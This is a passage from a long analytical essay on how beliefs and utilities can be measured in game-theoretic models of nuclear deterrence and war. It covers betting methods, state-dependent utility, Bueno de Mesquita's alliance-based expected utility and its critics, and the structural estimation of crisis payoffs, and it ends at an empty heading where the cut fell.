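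Rowena's preferences among her strategies are also hard to observe. Economists in Savage's tradition say that a person prefers one option to another if she chooses it when those are her only options. But restricting Rowena to two strategies would change her game with Colin, just as adding a bet does. Aumann and Drèze therefore treated her preferences among strategies as given, and admitted that they had "no totally satisfactory interpretation in terms of observable entities". They defended this by comparison with physics, where mass and energy are not directly observable either and a theory is justified by its observable implications.

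That is a defense of measurability in the weaker sense, and the comparison is generous, because physicists can check a mass with several instruments that ought to agree, while the main observable sign of Rowena's beliefs is the move she makes. Drèze (2005), in *Nested Identification of Subjective Probabilities*, showed how little a move may reveal. In his example, restated in whole numbers, a player has three options. The first has a utility of 8 if her opponent makes move A and 3 if he makes move B. The second has a utility of 6 either way. The third has a utility of 3 if he makes move A and 8 if he makes move B. She should pick the first option if she gives move A a probability above 3/5, the third if she gives it one below 2/5, and the second in between.

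If she picks the second option, we know only that her probability is between 2/5 and 3/5. If we also knew that she was indifferent between the first option and a sure 5.5, we could fix it at 1/2, but in a game we can't observe how she compares an option she rejected with a sure outcome. Drèze showed that the sets of admissible probabilities are nested, and get larger as we know less about the player's preferences. In a game, only the two largest sets can be derived from preferences we can observe. For one, we need to know all the strategies she considers best, and for the other, only the strategy she played. For both, we also need to know how she compares these strategies with sure outcomes.

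Drèze also saw an advantage in this, because a person choosing among the three options needs only to place her probability relative to 2/5 and 3/5, which is easier than naming it exactly. Similarly, Ellsberg's Soviet leader needs to know only whether q is above or below his critical risk. But an outsider who sees him wait learns only that q was not above his critical risk.

### What a prize is worth after a war

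Even if a bet on war doesn't affect anyone's behavior, it is still a flawed measure because the method assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event occurs. After a nuclear war, there may be nothing to buy and nobody to spend the money on, so no prize keeps its usual value. Utility that depends on which state of the world occurs is called state-dependent utility.

Suppose a minister believes that war has a probability of 0.2, and that a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to him after a war as in peace. A ticket that pays a dollar only if war occurs then has an expected value to him of 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. A ticket that pays a dollar with probability x, whether or not war occurs, has an expected value of x × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 0.82x. He values the two tickets equally when x is about 0.024, so the method gives his probability of war as 2.4%. If the prize is instead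 a place in a shelter, worth ten times as much to him in war as in peace, the same method gives 2/2.8, or 71%, although he still believes the probability is 20%.

Making the bets smaller does not help here, as it might have with the side bets, because the answer is the same for a cent as for a dollar. In a 1988 article that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that the probabilities a person reports can depend on utilities through the payments for reporting them and through other channels. A person whose fortune depends on the event has a stake in it before anyone offers a bet. To read probabilities from bets, then, the bets must be small and the rest of the person's fortune must be unrelated to the event, but nobody meets the second condition when the event is nuclear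 war.

State-dependent utility also undermines attempts to infer beliefs from ordinary decisions. Suppose a government can spend its money on hospitals or bomb shelters, and consider two ministers.

| | First minister | Second minister |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of war | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Peace, with hospitals | 9 | 8 |
| Peace, with shelters | 0 | 0 |
| War, with hospitals | −90 | −180 |
| War, with shelters | −40 | −80 |

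The second minister thinks that war is half as likely and twice as bad. He gives peace a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, and his utilities in peace are eight ninths of the first minister's. For both men, the expected utility is −10.8 for hospitals and −8 for shelters. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives the same products for both, so they will also agree on every other choice whose results vary between war and peace, and no number of such choices would show which minister is more worried about war.

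Savage's proof that a person's probabilities are unique does not remove the problem, because it assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state. His postulates rule out some ways utility might vary between states, but they allow all the utilities in one state to be scaled by the same factor, for example doubled if there is war.

Even a visible change in Soviet behavior would therefore be hard to interpret in the case of the missiles in Europe. Suppose the missiles lower the expected utility of waiting from −5 to −6. Soviet leaders may now fear a worse attack, with a utility of −120 instead of −100 and q still at 0.05, or they may think the same attack is more likely, with q at 0.06 instead of 0.05. They would make the same choices between waiting and striking either way. American reassurances might make an attack seem less likely, but they would do little about the fear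 of a worse one, which comes from the damage the missiles could do.

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler set out to derive probabilities and utilities together without restricting how a person's preferences in one state relate to those in another. A 2016 note with the same title generalizes their main result. It adds to the person's preferences among acts a second set of preferences, among lotteries with stated odds whose prizes combine a state with a consequence, such as "war, with shelters". If both sets of preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and agree with each other within each state, they yield a probability along with utilities that may differ between states.

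For example, we can offer each of the two ministers a choice between peace with shelters for certain and a lottery that gives war with shelters with a stated probability and peace with hospitals otherwise. The first minister accepts the lottery if the chance of war is at most 9/49, or about 18%. The second accepts no more than 8/88, or about 9%, because war is worse for him relative to the other outcomes. We can infer how bad war is for each man from these answers, and then infer how likely he thinks it is from his actual decisions on shelters and other matters.

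Nobody can run such a lottery, since it would have to start a war in some cases and prevent one in others. The minister can only say what he would choose. Ellsberg's critical risk depends on the same kind of hypothetical choice. So do Aumann and Drèze's hybrid lotteries if the outcomes include war itself, because a lottery that directly produces an American attack would have to do so even if Washington had decided to wait.

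What a government gives up to make war less likely again fixes only the product of the reduction in probability it expects and the utility it assigns to war. A government that gives up something worth 5 to it for a safer early-warning system may think that the system cuts the probability of war by 0.1 and that war has a utility of −50, or that the system cuts the probability by 0.05 and that war has a utility of −100.

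Theorists also disagree about which of the probabilities that fit a person's choices should count as the person's belief. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* compares two systems of axioms for state-dependent preferences. One depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so its results are not unique. The other, which builds on Karni and Schmeidler's system, gives a unique probability. This probability can differ from the standard one even when the person's preferences show no sign of depending on the state, and the paper defends it as the better account of the person's belief. The first minister would make the same decisions whichever probability was right, so decisions alone can't settle the dispute.

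### Whether rationality restricts beliefs

We would have less need to measure a player's beliefs if we could calculate them from the rules of the game. Kadane and Patrick Larkey started a dispute about this in *Management Science* with their paper *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). As Aumann and Drèze read them, Kadane and Larkey held that a player's problem is the same as any other decision under uncertainty. The player forms probabilities for the opponent's moves in whatever way seems best, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. This account gives no special standing to equilibrium or to reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. Kadane and Larkey recommended fields such as cognitive psychology for help with the probabilities.

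John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, that fact is relevant to what each should believe about the opponent. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

In the arms race from Zagare's chapter, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. A state that knows its rival is rational and has these preferences should expect it to arm, so assigning a probability of 0.9 to restraint would look like a mistake. On Kadane and Larkey's view, however, that probability is coherent. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) restates their argument that no rule of rational belief dictates how a player should judge the other players' choices,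 and that whether those players are rational is an empirical question.

The dispute matters more for measurement than for advice about arms races. If Kadane and Larkey are right, we could not be sure what a leader expects even if we knew every payoff in a crisis, so we need evidence about that particular leader. They thought the difference between a game played once and a game played repeatedly was more important than conventional theory made it. This makes sense because a long record of play is evidence about an opponent, and nuclear crises provide only a short record.

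On Harsanyi's view, we need to measure payoffs rather than beliefs, because if we know the payoffs and know that the players expect each other to be rational, we can calculate what each of them expects. But Vick's −10 and Ellsberg's −70 show how poorly we know the payoffs. Even accurate payoffs may be consistent with several different beliefs. In Aumann and Drèze's original game, Rowena's probability for Right is 1 in one equilibrium, 0 in another, and 1/8 in a third, where both players choose at random. Harsanyi's later theory with Selten selects 1 for the original game and 0 once both side bets are added. Someone who accepts this theory cannot use those bets to check it, because the theory implies that they change Rowena's belief.

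Both sides seem partly right. Evidence that an opponent is rational should influence what one expects of him, but it is only evidence, and it may be weak. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a 1983 response to the exchange that focused particularly on bidding, proposed models that combine rational analysis of the situation with other factors. Drèze later gave game theory a similar role, arguing that it helps a player form expectations about an opponent much as statistics helps someone form expectations about nature. His theorem with Aumann does not require Colin's play to be optimal in any sense, so it is compatible with Kadane and Larkey's view of what a player may believe. However, Aumann and Drèze thought that Kadane, Larkey and other writers on the subject had not noticed that the standard way of constructing the probabilities fails in games.

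### Bets that depend on one's own move

Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle tried to keep bets as the foundation while also limiting what players may expect of each other. They drew on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a rational person never accepts a set of bets on which an opponent can profit without risk. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990), they imagined an observer who bets with all the players at once.

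In their scheme, a player's bets depend on the move she makes. If Rowena plays Bottom when she could have played Top, she evidently prefers Bottom's payoffs at that moment, so she should be willing to accept a bet that gives her a small fraction of Bottom's payoffs and takes away the same fraction of Top's. In Aumann and Drèze's original game, she wins 7 on this bet if Colin plays Right and loses 1 if he plays Left, or any small multiple of those amounts. The observer learns that she must give Right a probability of at least 1/8 if she plays Bottom, but not whether she will play it.

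One of Nau and McCardle's examples shows how such bets can limit the outcome of a game. In the game below, Top is always better for Rowena than Bottom.

| | Colin plays Left | Colin plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena plays Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rowena plays Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

The observer takes Rowena's bet on Bottom at double size, so she loses 2 whenever she plays Bottom. He also takes Colin's bet on Right, which pays Colin 1 if Rowena plays Bottom and costs him 1 if she plays Top. The observer gains 1 from Top with Right, 2 from Bottom with Left, and 1 from Bottom with Right. No money changes hands if the players choose Top and Left, so he can't lose.

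Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no such scheme can exploit it. They proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator may draw the players' moves at random and tell each player only their own move. Each player does best by following this advice if the others follow theirs. An ordinary equilibrium is the special case in which the players' random choices are independent.

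This answers Kadane and Larkey only if one accepts that the players are jointly responsible for their losses. Colin may play Right because he thinks Rowena will probably blunder. His own belief is coherent and might be correct, and if it is, Rowena loses money to the observer. Nau and McCardle's standard still excludes his choice, because players who meet it do not bet on each other's irrationality. This rule about bets is close to the information Harsanyi wanted to keep. A government whose rival may blunder has no reason to adopt the standard.

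Even with the rule, the limits can be very loose. In all three of Aumann and Drèze's games, Rowena's bet on Bottom wins 7 or loses 1, and the other bets of this kind are also the same. Top with Left and Bottom with Right are both correlated equilibria, so Rowena's probability for Right can be anything from 0 to 1. Nau (2011) explained in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* that these bets reveal how a player gains by changing her own move but not how she gains when others change theirs. The side bets that turned the original game into a Stag Hunt altered the second kind of gain.

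Players could narrow the range by accepting further bets. For instance, Rowena might announce that if she plays Bottom, she gives Right a probability of 1. Nau and McCardle warned that asking players for exact probabilities must not disturb the game. A player would not want the odds he quotes to reveal his private information or his intended move, so Nau and McCardle asked only for probabilities conditional on each move he might make. They thought requiring exact answers would still change how the game unfolds, because the players would have to agree on which equilibrium they were playing, even if this had not mattered before.

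Nau also regarded public betting as a way to make beliefs common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. This is useful in a market, but in a nuclear crisis it could give a government a reason to refuse to bet or to quote false odds. Nau acknowledged motives for secrecy and deception, but he took as given how much information a player is willing to reveal. Governments that hide their fears may be willing to reveal almost none.

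The changing value of money also distorts these bets. Nau showed that if players are risk averse and have a lot at stake, their bets reveal only risk-neutral probabilities, which are beliefs multiplied by the relative value of an extra dollar in each outcome. The 2.4% from the first bet on war is a risk-neutral probability. Nau's example is matching pennies, a game in which Rowena wins a dollar if the two moves match and Colin wins it if they do not. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a player after losing as after winning, the bets that reveal the rules of the game are compatible with betting odds on Colin's playing Left that imply any probability from 0.2 to 0.8.

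Risk-averse players would rather not play this game, since it gives them risk with no average gain. Nau pointed out that they could cancel the risk by betting with each other. If Colin pays Rowena a dollar whenever the moves differ, and she pays him a dollar whenever they match, every payoff becomes zero and neither player has a reason to care what the other will do.

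## Reading states' utilities from their alliances

Vick and Ellsberg used made-up numbers to show how their models worked. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wanted numbers for actual governments, including ones whose leaders had died long before. In *The War Trap* (1981), he calculated the expected utility of war for pairs of states without questioning their leaders, using records of the states' alliances, their strength and the distance between them.

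He assumed that states generally ally with states they agree with, so the more allies two governments share, the more similar their goals probably are. He also assumed that the winner of a war can impose its policies on the loser. A state therefore has more to gain from victory, and more to lose from defeat, if its alliances are very different from its opponent's.

### From treaties to an expected utility

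*Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reproduces the alliance data for Germany and Russia in 1914. A defense pact counts as 3, a neutrality or non-aggression pact as 2, an entente (a looser promise to consult) as 1, and no agreement as 0. Each state gets a 3 for its commitment to itself.

| State | Germany's tie | Russia's tie | Share of Europe's capabilities |
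|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Russia | 0 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Britain | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| France | 0 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Austria-Hungary | 3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Italy | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Romania | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 13 other states | 0 | 0 | 0.12 in total |

Bueno de Mesquita compared such lists with Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that runs from 1, when two lists rank everything in the same order, to −1, when the orders are opposite. The 20 states form 190 pairs. In 13 pairs, Germany and Russia both had a stronger tie to the same state. Each of these pairs consists of Italy and one of the 13 states that neither had a treaty with. In 11 pairs, such as Austria-Hungary and France, Germany had a stronger tie to one state and Russia to the other. In the rest, at least one of them ranked the two states equally. Tau-b is the difference, 13 − 11 = 2, divided by about 66, a figure that adjusts for the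 equal rankings, which gives 0.03.

A state's similarity to itself is 1. If Germany wins and Russia has to adopt German alliances, Germany gains 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If Germany loses and has to adopt Russian alliances, it loses 0.97. Peace has a utility of 0.

The probability of winning comes from capabilities. The usual index averages a country's shares of total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. If no other state takes part, Germany's probability of beating Russia is its share of their combined capabilities, 0.25/0.46, or 0.54. The expected utility of attacking is then

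0.54 × 0.97 + 0.46 × (−0.97) = 0.08

which is better than peace. But armies weaken as they travel, so Bueno de Mesquita discounted capabilities by distance. If Germany lost a fifth of its strength by fighting in the east, its probability of winning would drop to 0.49 and the expected utility to −0.02.

Other states may also join. Bueno de Mesquita assumed that they help whichever side they would rather see win, whether or not a treaty obliges them to. The book has separate terms for these states, but adding their capabilities to those of the side they join illustrates the idea. If Austria-Hungary joins the weakened Germany while France and Britain join Russia, Germany's probability of winning is 0.36 and the expected utility of attacking is −0.26. If Britain stays out, the expected utility is −0.02 again. So the size of the expected loss depends mostly on whether Britain joins, and its only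 tie to either country was an entente with Russia.

### What the test found

Bueno de Mesquita held that a state will start a war only if its expected utility is positive, and may not start one even then. He tested this on serious threats, military interventions and wars between states. Entropic Thoughts' *War*, an essay on his book, reports that 76% of the states that initiated a conflict had a positive expected utility, compared with 14% of their opponents. If two states were in a conflict and one of them, picked at random, had a positive expected utility, the probability that it was the initiator is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.14), or 84%.

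That is impressive for such simple data. The 24% of initiators without a positive value count as failures of the theory, because the coding rules were fixed and the analyst could not adjust a utility afterward to fit. No fixed rules prevented that kind of adjustment to Vick's −10.

Predicting whether a war will happen is much harder than identifying who started one. According to the same essay, 68% of random pairs of states have a negative expected utility of war, so about 32% have a positive one, and nearly all of these are at peace. Suppose the chance that one state attacks a particular other state in a given year is 1 in 1,000. If the two sets of figures are comparable, a positive expected utility multiplies that chance by only 0.76/0.32, raising it to about 2.4 in 1,000.

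### Wagner's rival reading

In the two-state version used for Germany and Russia, the expected utility can be written as

(2 × probability of winning − 1) × (1 − tau-b)

The second factor is never negative, so the result is positive exactly when the probability of winning is above one half. A test that looks only at whether the result is positive would give the same answer if the 0.97 were 0.2 or 1.5. It checks whether the stronger state starts the war. The alliance data can change the answer only through the terms for other states and for expected changes in policy.

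In *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984), R. Harrison Wagner argued that Bueno de Mesquita's full theory does not follow from its assumptions, and that the version Bueno de Mesquita tested makes more sense as a form of a different theory, one his book claimed to have discredited. If Wagner was right, the 76% is still evidence, but it may support the rival theory. Wagner also noticed that Bueno de Mesquita's book reports ten expected utilities as .000 or −.000, which he took to be very small numbers on either side of zero. In those cases, the theory's success or failure depends on differences too small to show in three decimal places, and nobody can measure alliances or military strength that accurately.

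The formula also makes the strong assumption that every leader would gain exactly as much utility from victory as they would lose from defeat, so peace is always halfway between the two. In a standard gamble, every leader would therefore be indifferent between peace and an even chance of victory or defeat. Nobody had offered the leaders this choice, and it is hard to believe that they would all have been indifferent.

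### Adding attitudes to risk

Bueno de Mesquita changed this in *The War Trap Revisited* (1985) by allowing curved utility functions, so that the utility of peace need not be halfway between those of defeat and victory. A cautious leader might refuse to fight with less than a 75% chance of winning, while a bold one might fight with any chance above 30%.

The revision also removed a tendency to compare utilities between states. The original calculation uses the same number, 0.97, for Germany's potential gain and Russia's potential loss, as if both states' utilities were measured in the same unit. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities cannot be compared in this way. Bueno de Mesquita reported that the new model reproduced several of the earlier results and that the old model was a special case of it.

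He also used alliances to infer how cautious each state was. O'Neill (1998) explains in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that the method measures a state's insecurity by adding up the expected utilities that other states would get from attacking it, given the policies it has chosen. Suppose this total could range from 2, with the safest choice of alliances, to 10, with the most dangerous, and the state's actual total is 3. The state is only an eighth of the way from the safest position to the most dangerous, so the method classifies it as strongly averse to risk.

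O'Neill objected that a state may be safe by luck. The alliances it wants for other reasons may happen to be the ones that protect it, and then a reckless leader would get the same score as a cautious one. The method also uses expected utilities derived from alliance data, so any error in those utilities carries over into the measure of risk.

His more basic objection was that risk aversion, as economists define it, doesn't make sense for most decisions about war. A person is risk-averse about money if she would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $200 or nothing. We can say this because $100 is the average of $200 and nothing, whatever she thinks of them. But there is no average of winning a war and losing one. To call a leader risk-averse in the economists' sense, we need an interval scale of outcomes, on which equal distances represent equal changes, and it must not depend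 on the leader's preferences.

According to O'Neill, Bueno de Mesquita's original theory supplied a scale by placing defeat, peace and victory at equal distances from each other. A leader then counts as risk-averse if the utility of peace is above the midpoint between the other two. O'Neill pointed out that the answer can change if the analyst merely describes the outcomes in more detail. Suppose a leader's utilities are 10 for defeat, 60 for peace and 100 for victory. The midpoint between defeat and victory is 55, so the leader is risk-averse. Now divide defeat into a bad defeat (0), an ordinary one (10) and an indecisive one (30), and space all five outcomes equally:

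| Outcome | Position on the scale | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defeat | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary defeat | 2 | 10 |
| Indecisive defeat | 3 | 30 |
| Peace | 4 | 60 |
| Victory | 5 | 100 |

Each step up now adds more utility than the one before, so the leader looks risk-seeking even though their preferences haven't changed.

O'Neill suggested comparing leaders with each other instead. Suppose two leaders both rank victory above peace and peace above defeat. If one would choose war only when the probability of victory is at least 80%, and the other requires only 60%, the first is more risk-averse, however the outcomes are spaced. Neither is necessarily risk-averse in an absolute sense. This definition is sound, but applying it requires leaders' answers to standard gambles, which alliance records do not contain.

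### Whether similar alliances mean similar aims

Tau-b was the first part of the method that other researchers replaced. In 1999, Signorino and Ritter argued that it measures whether two states rank their ties in the same order, when it should measure whether the ties are the same. Suppose one state has defense pacts with two countries and nothing with two others, so its ties are scored 3, 3, 0 and 0. Another state has only ententes with the first two, so its ties are scored 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their tau-b is 1, the highest possible value, even though the first state has promised to fight for its partners and the second has promised only to consult them.

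Signorino and Ritter proposed a score called S, which adds up the differences between the two lists and divides by the largest possible total:

S = 1 − 2 × (sum of differences) / (largest possible sum)

In the four-country example, the differences add up to 4 out of a possible 12, so S is 0.33. For Germany and Russia in 1914, they add up to 18 out of a possible 60, so S is 0.4, which suggests moderate similarity even though the two countries were about to fight each other. Signorino and Ritter's measure can also weight each tie by the capabilities of the state it concerns, so that Britain counts for more than Albania. With these weights, S for Germany and Russia drops to −0.46.

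*Choice or Circumstance?* (Häge 2011) showed that the unweighted version of S makes the United Kingdom look more similar to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War. Most states have few alliances, so for any two of them there are many countries that neither has a treaty with, and S counts these shared absences as similarity.

Häge preferred measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtract the agreement expected by chance. If we record only whether a tie exists, Germany and Russia each have four ties, counting the one with themselves, and they agree about 14 of the 20 states. If each had placed its four ties at random, they would agree about 13.6 states on average. Kappa is the excess over chance agreement divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.4/6.4, or about 0.06. Häge also repeated a published study of whether capitalism promotes peace and found that the choice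 of measure can substantially change the statistical conclusions.

The similarity of a single pair of countries is therefore 0.03, 0.4, −0.46 or 0.06, depending on the formula. It also depends on individual treaties. All of the agreement in Germany and Russia's tau-b comes from Italy, which stayed neutral in 1914 and joined Germany's enemies in 1915. If we change Germany's tie with Italy from 3 to 0, tau-b drops from 0.03 to −0.20.

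A better formula won't help if alliances are poor evidence of what states want. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* argues that researchers use alliances mainly because the data exist. In the database it examines, only about 35% of alliances include a promise of defense, while 56% include a promise not to attack each other, which states often make because they distrust each other. Russia signed a non-aggression agreement with Belize in 2018, but the database records no alliance between the United States and Israel as of 1991.

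One of Bueno de Mesquita's more surprising findings, which he presented as support for his theory, is that serious conflict is more likely between very close allies than between enemies. But neighbors with a history of quarrels have more reason than distant countries to sign treaties with each other, and also more opportunities to fight. The finding could therefore be true even if the alliance score were unrelated to how much two states agree.

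### Prediction without measurement

After the political scientist Stephen Walt criticized this style of research, Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow defended it in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* (1999). They argued that mathematics forces researchers to state their assumptions, which lets others find mistakes. They gave an example of their own, a published "equilibrium" that turned out to be an error. They also held that evidence falsifies a theory only when an alternative fits the whole range of predictions better.

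This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the assumptions of *The War Trap* are unrealistic. It is a weaker answer to Wagner, who objected that an alternative fits the tested version at least as well. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow also put logical consistency ahead of evidence, so Wagner's claim that the theory does not follow from its assumptions becomes more serious. They listed among the achievements of formal theory Morrow's finding that in many alliances one state gives up some of its freedom in exchange for the other's protection. The partners in such an alliance want different things, which makes it awkward to infer shared aims from shared allies.

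The alliance score has two advantages over Ellsberg's −70. Anyone can repeat the procedure that produces it, and calculating it from old treaties cannot alarm the governments that signed them. But it is less clear whose preferences the score represents. The Franco-Russian defense pact dates from 1893, so part of Russia's score in 1914 reflects a decision by Tsar Alexander III, who had died twenty years earlier.

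A successful prediction would be evidence that the score measures utility only if the prediction depended on the score. In the two-state formula it doesn't, because relative strength alone determines whether expected utility is positive. A better test would compare states with the same chance of winning and check whether those whose alliances are less similar to their opponents' attack more often. Even a positive result would show only that the score rises with utility. The formula also assumes that a change in tau-b from 0.9 to 0.8 is worth exactly as much as a change from 0.1 to 0, and no leader's choices support that assumption.

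The exact values would matter if the formula included the losses from fighting. With no discount for distance and no other states involved, attacking Russia is worth 0.08 to Germany using tau-b, 0.05 using unweighted S and 0.13 using weighted S. If fighting would reduce Germany's utility by 0.07 on the same scale, Germany should attack according to tau-b and weighted S but not according to unweighted S. To estimate that reduction, however, we would need to know how many dead soldiers are equivalent to a given difference in alliances. We could in principle learn this from a standard gamble, but not from the treaties.

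### Scoring ideology instead of treaties

*The Calculus of Conviction*, a 2026 research topic at Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional education, proposes using different evidence in predictive models like those Bueno de Mesquita developed. To model nuclear deterrence of theocratic autocracies, it would quantify "ideological sentiment" and replace utilities based on outcomes with "language-based" ones.

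The proposal's motive is sensible, because a government that sees a conflict as a religious duty may accept losses that would deter others, and one could not infer this from its casualties or treaties. However, the proposal contains no utilities and no procedure for deriving them from a regime's language. It lists about a dozen student papers as related work, most of which argue that standard models neglect emotion, culture or the way a leader frames a decision. According to the list, one of them, on how nuclear deterrence is changing, does not quantify ideological sentiment.

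The closest thing to a measurement comes from a 2025 thesis by Major John Garrison on the Taiwan Strait. He used language models such as GPT-4 to clean and score more than two million words of official articles and speeches, and built a database that tracks how escalatory the rhetoric is. The procedure is repeatable, and researchers could check whether harsher language tends to come before military action. But it scores only rhetoric, which may become more escalatory because a government cares more about the issue, expects a conflict, or wants to frighten an opponent into backing down.

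Suppose a regime's speeches score 0.9 for hostility and its rival's score 0.3. Neither score measures the probability of nuclear retaliation that either government would accept in exchange for victory. To learn that, researchers would have to connect the scores to decisions that carried a known risk, for example by estimating payoffs statistically from past crises. A government that knew about the scoring could also change its speeches without changing its plans, and speeches are much easier to change than treaties.

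## Estimating payoffs from the outcomes of past crises

Alliance records can't show which formula for turning treaties into utilities is right. Another approach looks at what states did in past crises and infers the payoffs that would make those actions worthwhile. In 1989, political scientists debated in the journal *World Politics* whether such an exercise could prove anything.

Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, defended the theory against several books that had used detailed histories of crises to argue that it fails. In their version, a would-be attacker holds back if it estimates that attacking has a lower expected utility than leaving things as they are. The two disagreed about whether leaders ever make such calculations, but thought it didn't matter as long as leaders behave as the axioms require. They also distrusted leaders' accounts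 of their own motives, and pointed out that a test based on those accounts tests the theory and the accuracy of the accounts together.

Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, replied that someone still has to specify each leader's utilities, beliefs and perceived options, and can do so in almost any way. If an analyst may add factors after the event until a decision looks rational, no decision can count against the theory. Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, argued that values and beliefs come from outside the theory and that only empirical research can supply them. He also rejected Achen and Snidal's comparison of statesmen to athletes, because statesmen face far fewer and more complicated situations and rarely get clear feedback. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, added that the theory can't predict individual cases without a way to operationalise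 its terms.

Suppose a state attacks its rival's ally even though the rival has promised to fight. The attacker assigns a utility of 0 to peace and −10 to war with the rival. It may have estimated the chance of retaliation at 0.4 and valued the prize at 10, so that attacking had an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Or it may have estimated the chance at 0.8 and valued the prize at 50, which gives 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. A low estimate of the chance of retaliation and a high value on the prize explain the attack equally well, so Lebow and Stein were right about single cases.

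Achen and Snidal were right that the theory still makes a testable claim, because under either explanation attacking becomes less attractive if war gets worse. A second crisis could also help distinguish between the explanations. If war now has a utility of −14, attacking is worth 0.4 to the first attacker and −1.2 to the second, so only the first still attacks. But an analyst who prefers the second explanation could say that the prize had also risen to 60, and the second crisis would then no longer distinguish between them. The theory can fail a test only if the analyst has to use the same numbers, or the same rule for setting them, in every crisis.

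### Values that a leader won't trade

Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, a chapter of *Prisoners of Reason*, objected that applying game theory requires assuming that only consequences matter, that each actor maximizes individually, and that a single criterion covers everything worth having. These assumptions leave no room for values that can't be weighed against each other, or for keeping an agreement because one accepts it as legitimate.

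Amadae's main case is President Jimmy Carter. His moral scruples made it hard to believe that he would order massive nuclear retaliation, yet in 1980 he signed a directive that prepared the United States to fight a prolonged nuclear war. Like the feelings about killing that Rapoport thought strategists ignored, such scruples don't by themselves refute the theory, because they lower the president's utility for retaliation. Amadae also held that the theory treats utility as transferable between people, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can't even be compared between players, and the deterrence models considered so far don't need them to be.

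The objection to a single criterion is harder to answer. A leader may refuse to say what risk of losing a city he would accept to keep a promise, because he doesn't think one can be traded for the other. He then has no point of indifference in a standard gamble and so no utility to measure, though a statistical procedure based on the assumption that he has one will still produce a number for it.

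### From outcomes back to payoffs

*Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (Signorino 1999) introduced to the study of war a form of what economists call structural estimation, which holds the analyst to one rule for inferring payoffs. The researcher writes down a game, adds a random error to each payoff, and finds the payoffs that make the observed outcomes most probable. Earlier studies had mostly used standard regressions, in which one state's decision doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do. According to Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), Signorino's simulations showed that such regressions can lead to conclusions opposite to the truth.

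The simplest deterrence game has two moves. An attacker decides whether to attack a smaller country, and if it does, a defender decides whether to fight or give in. Call the defender's utilities w for war and c for giving in. The attacker's are W for war, C for a victory that the defender doesn't oppose, and S for the status quo. Each true utility is one of these values plus an error that only the player itself knows. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, assumed that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability d that the defender fights is then

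d = Φ[(w − c) / (σ√2)]

and the probability a that the attacker attacks is

a = Φ[(dW + (1 − d)C − S) / (σ√(d² + (1 − d)² + 1))]

Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 0.5 and Φ(1) about 0.84. The top of the second fraction is the expected utility of attacking minus that of holding back, and the bottom reflects how much the errors could change the comparison.

Suppose w is 1, c is 0, W is −2, C is 2, S is 0 and σ is 1. The defender fights with probability 0.76, so attacking has an expected utility of about −1.04, and the attacker attacks with probability 0.21. In 100 such crises, we should see about 79 without an attack, 5 in which the defender gives in, and 16 wars.

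If we multiply all five utilities and σ by 10, both probabilities stay the same, so we could not distinguish the two sets of payoffs however many crises we observed. We can therefore estimate payoffs only relative to the size of the error, and Signorino and Tarar, like most researchers, set σ to 1. This is harmless for one player, since the unit of utility is arbitrary, but it matters when we assume the same σ for every crisis. If one government's private concerns are harder to guess than another's, its behavior will look more random, and we will mistake that difference for a difference in payoffs.

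The problem from the 1989 dispute also arises here. Even if we observed thousands of crises exactly like this one, we could infer from the share of attacks only that the attacker's expected utility from attacking is −1.04. We couldn't infer the separate utilities of the prize and the war, because values of 5 and about −2.95 fit exactly as well as 2 and −2. This is a failure of identification, because even unlimited evidence of this kind wouldn't determine the two values.

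To separate them, we need crises that differ in how likely the defender is to fight but not in the attacker's payoffs. If d drops to 0.5, an attacker with payoffs of 2 and −2 attacks half the time, while one with 5 and −2.95 attacks about 80% of the time. So we have to find a variable that affects only the defender's utilities. Signorino and Tarar used, among other things, the defender's trade with the country it protects. But a country that trades a lot may also be worth more to the attacker, in which case trade affects the attacker's payoffs too.

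### Fifty-eight crises

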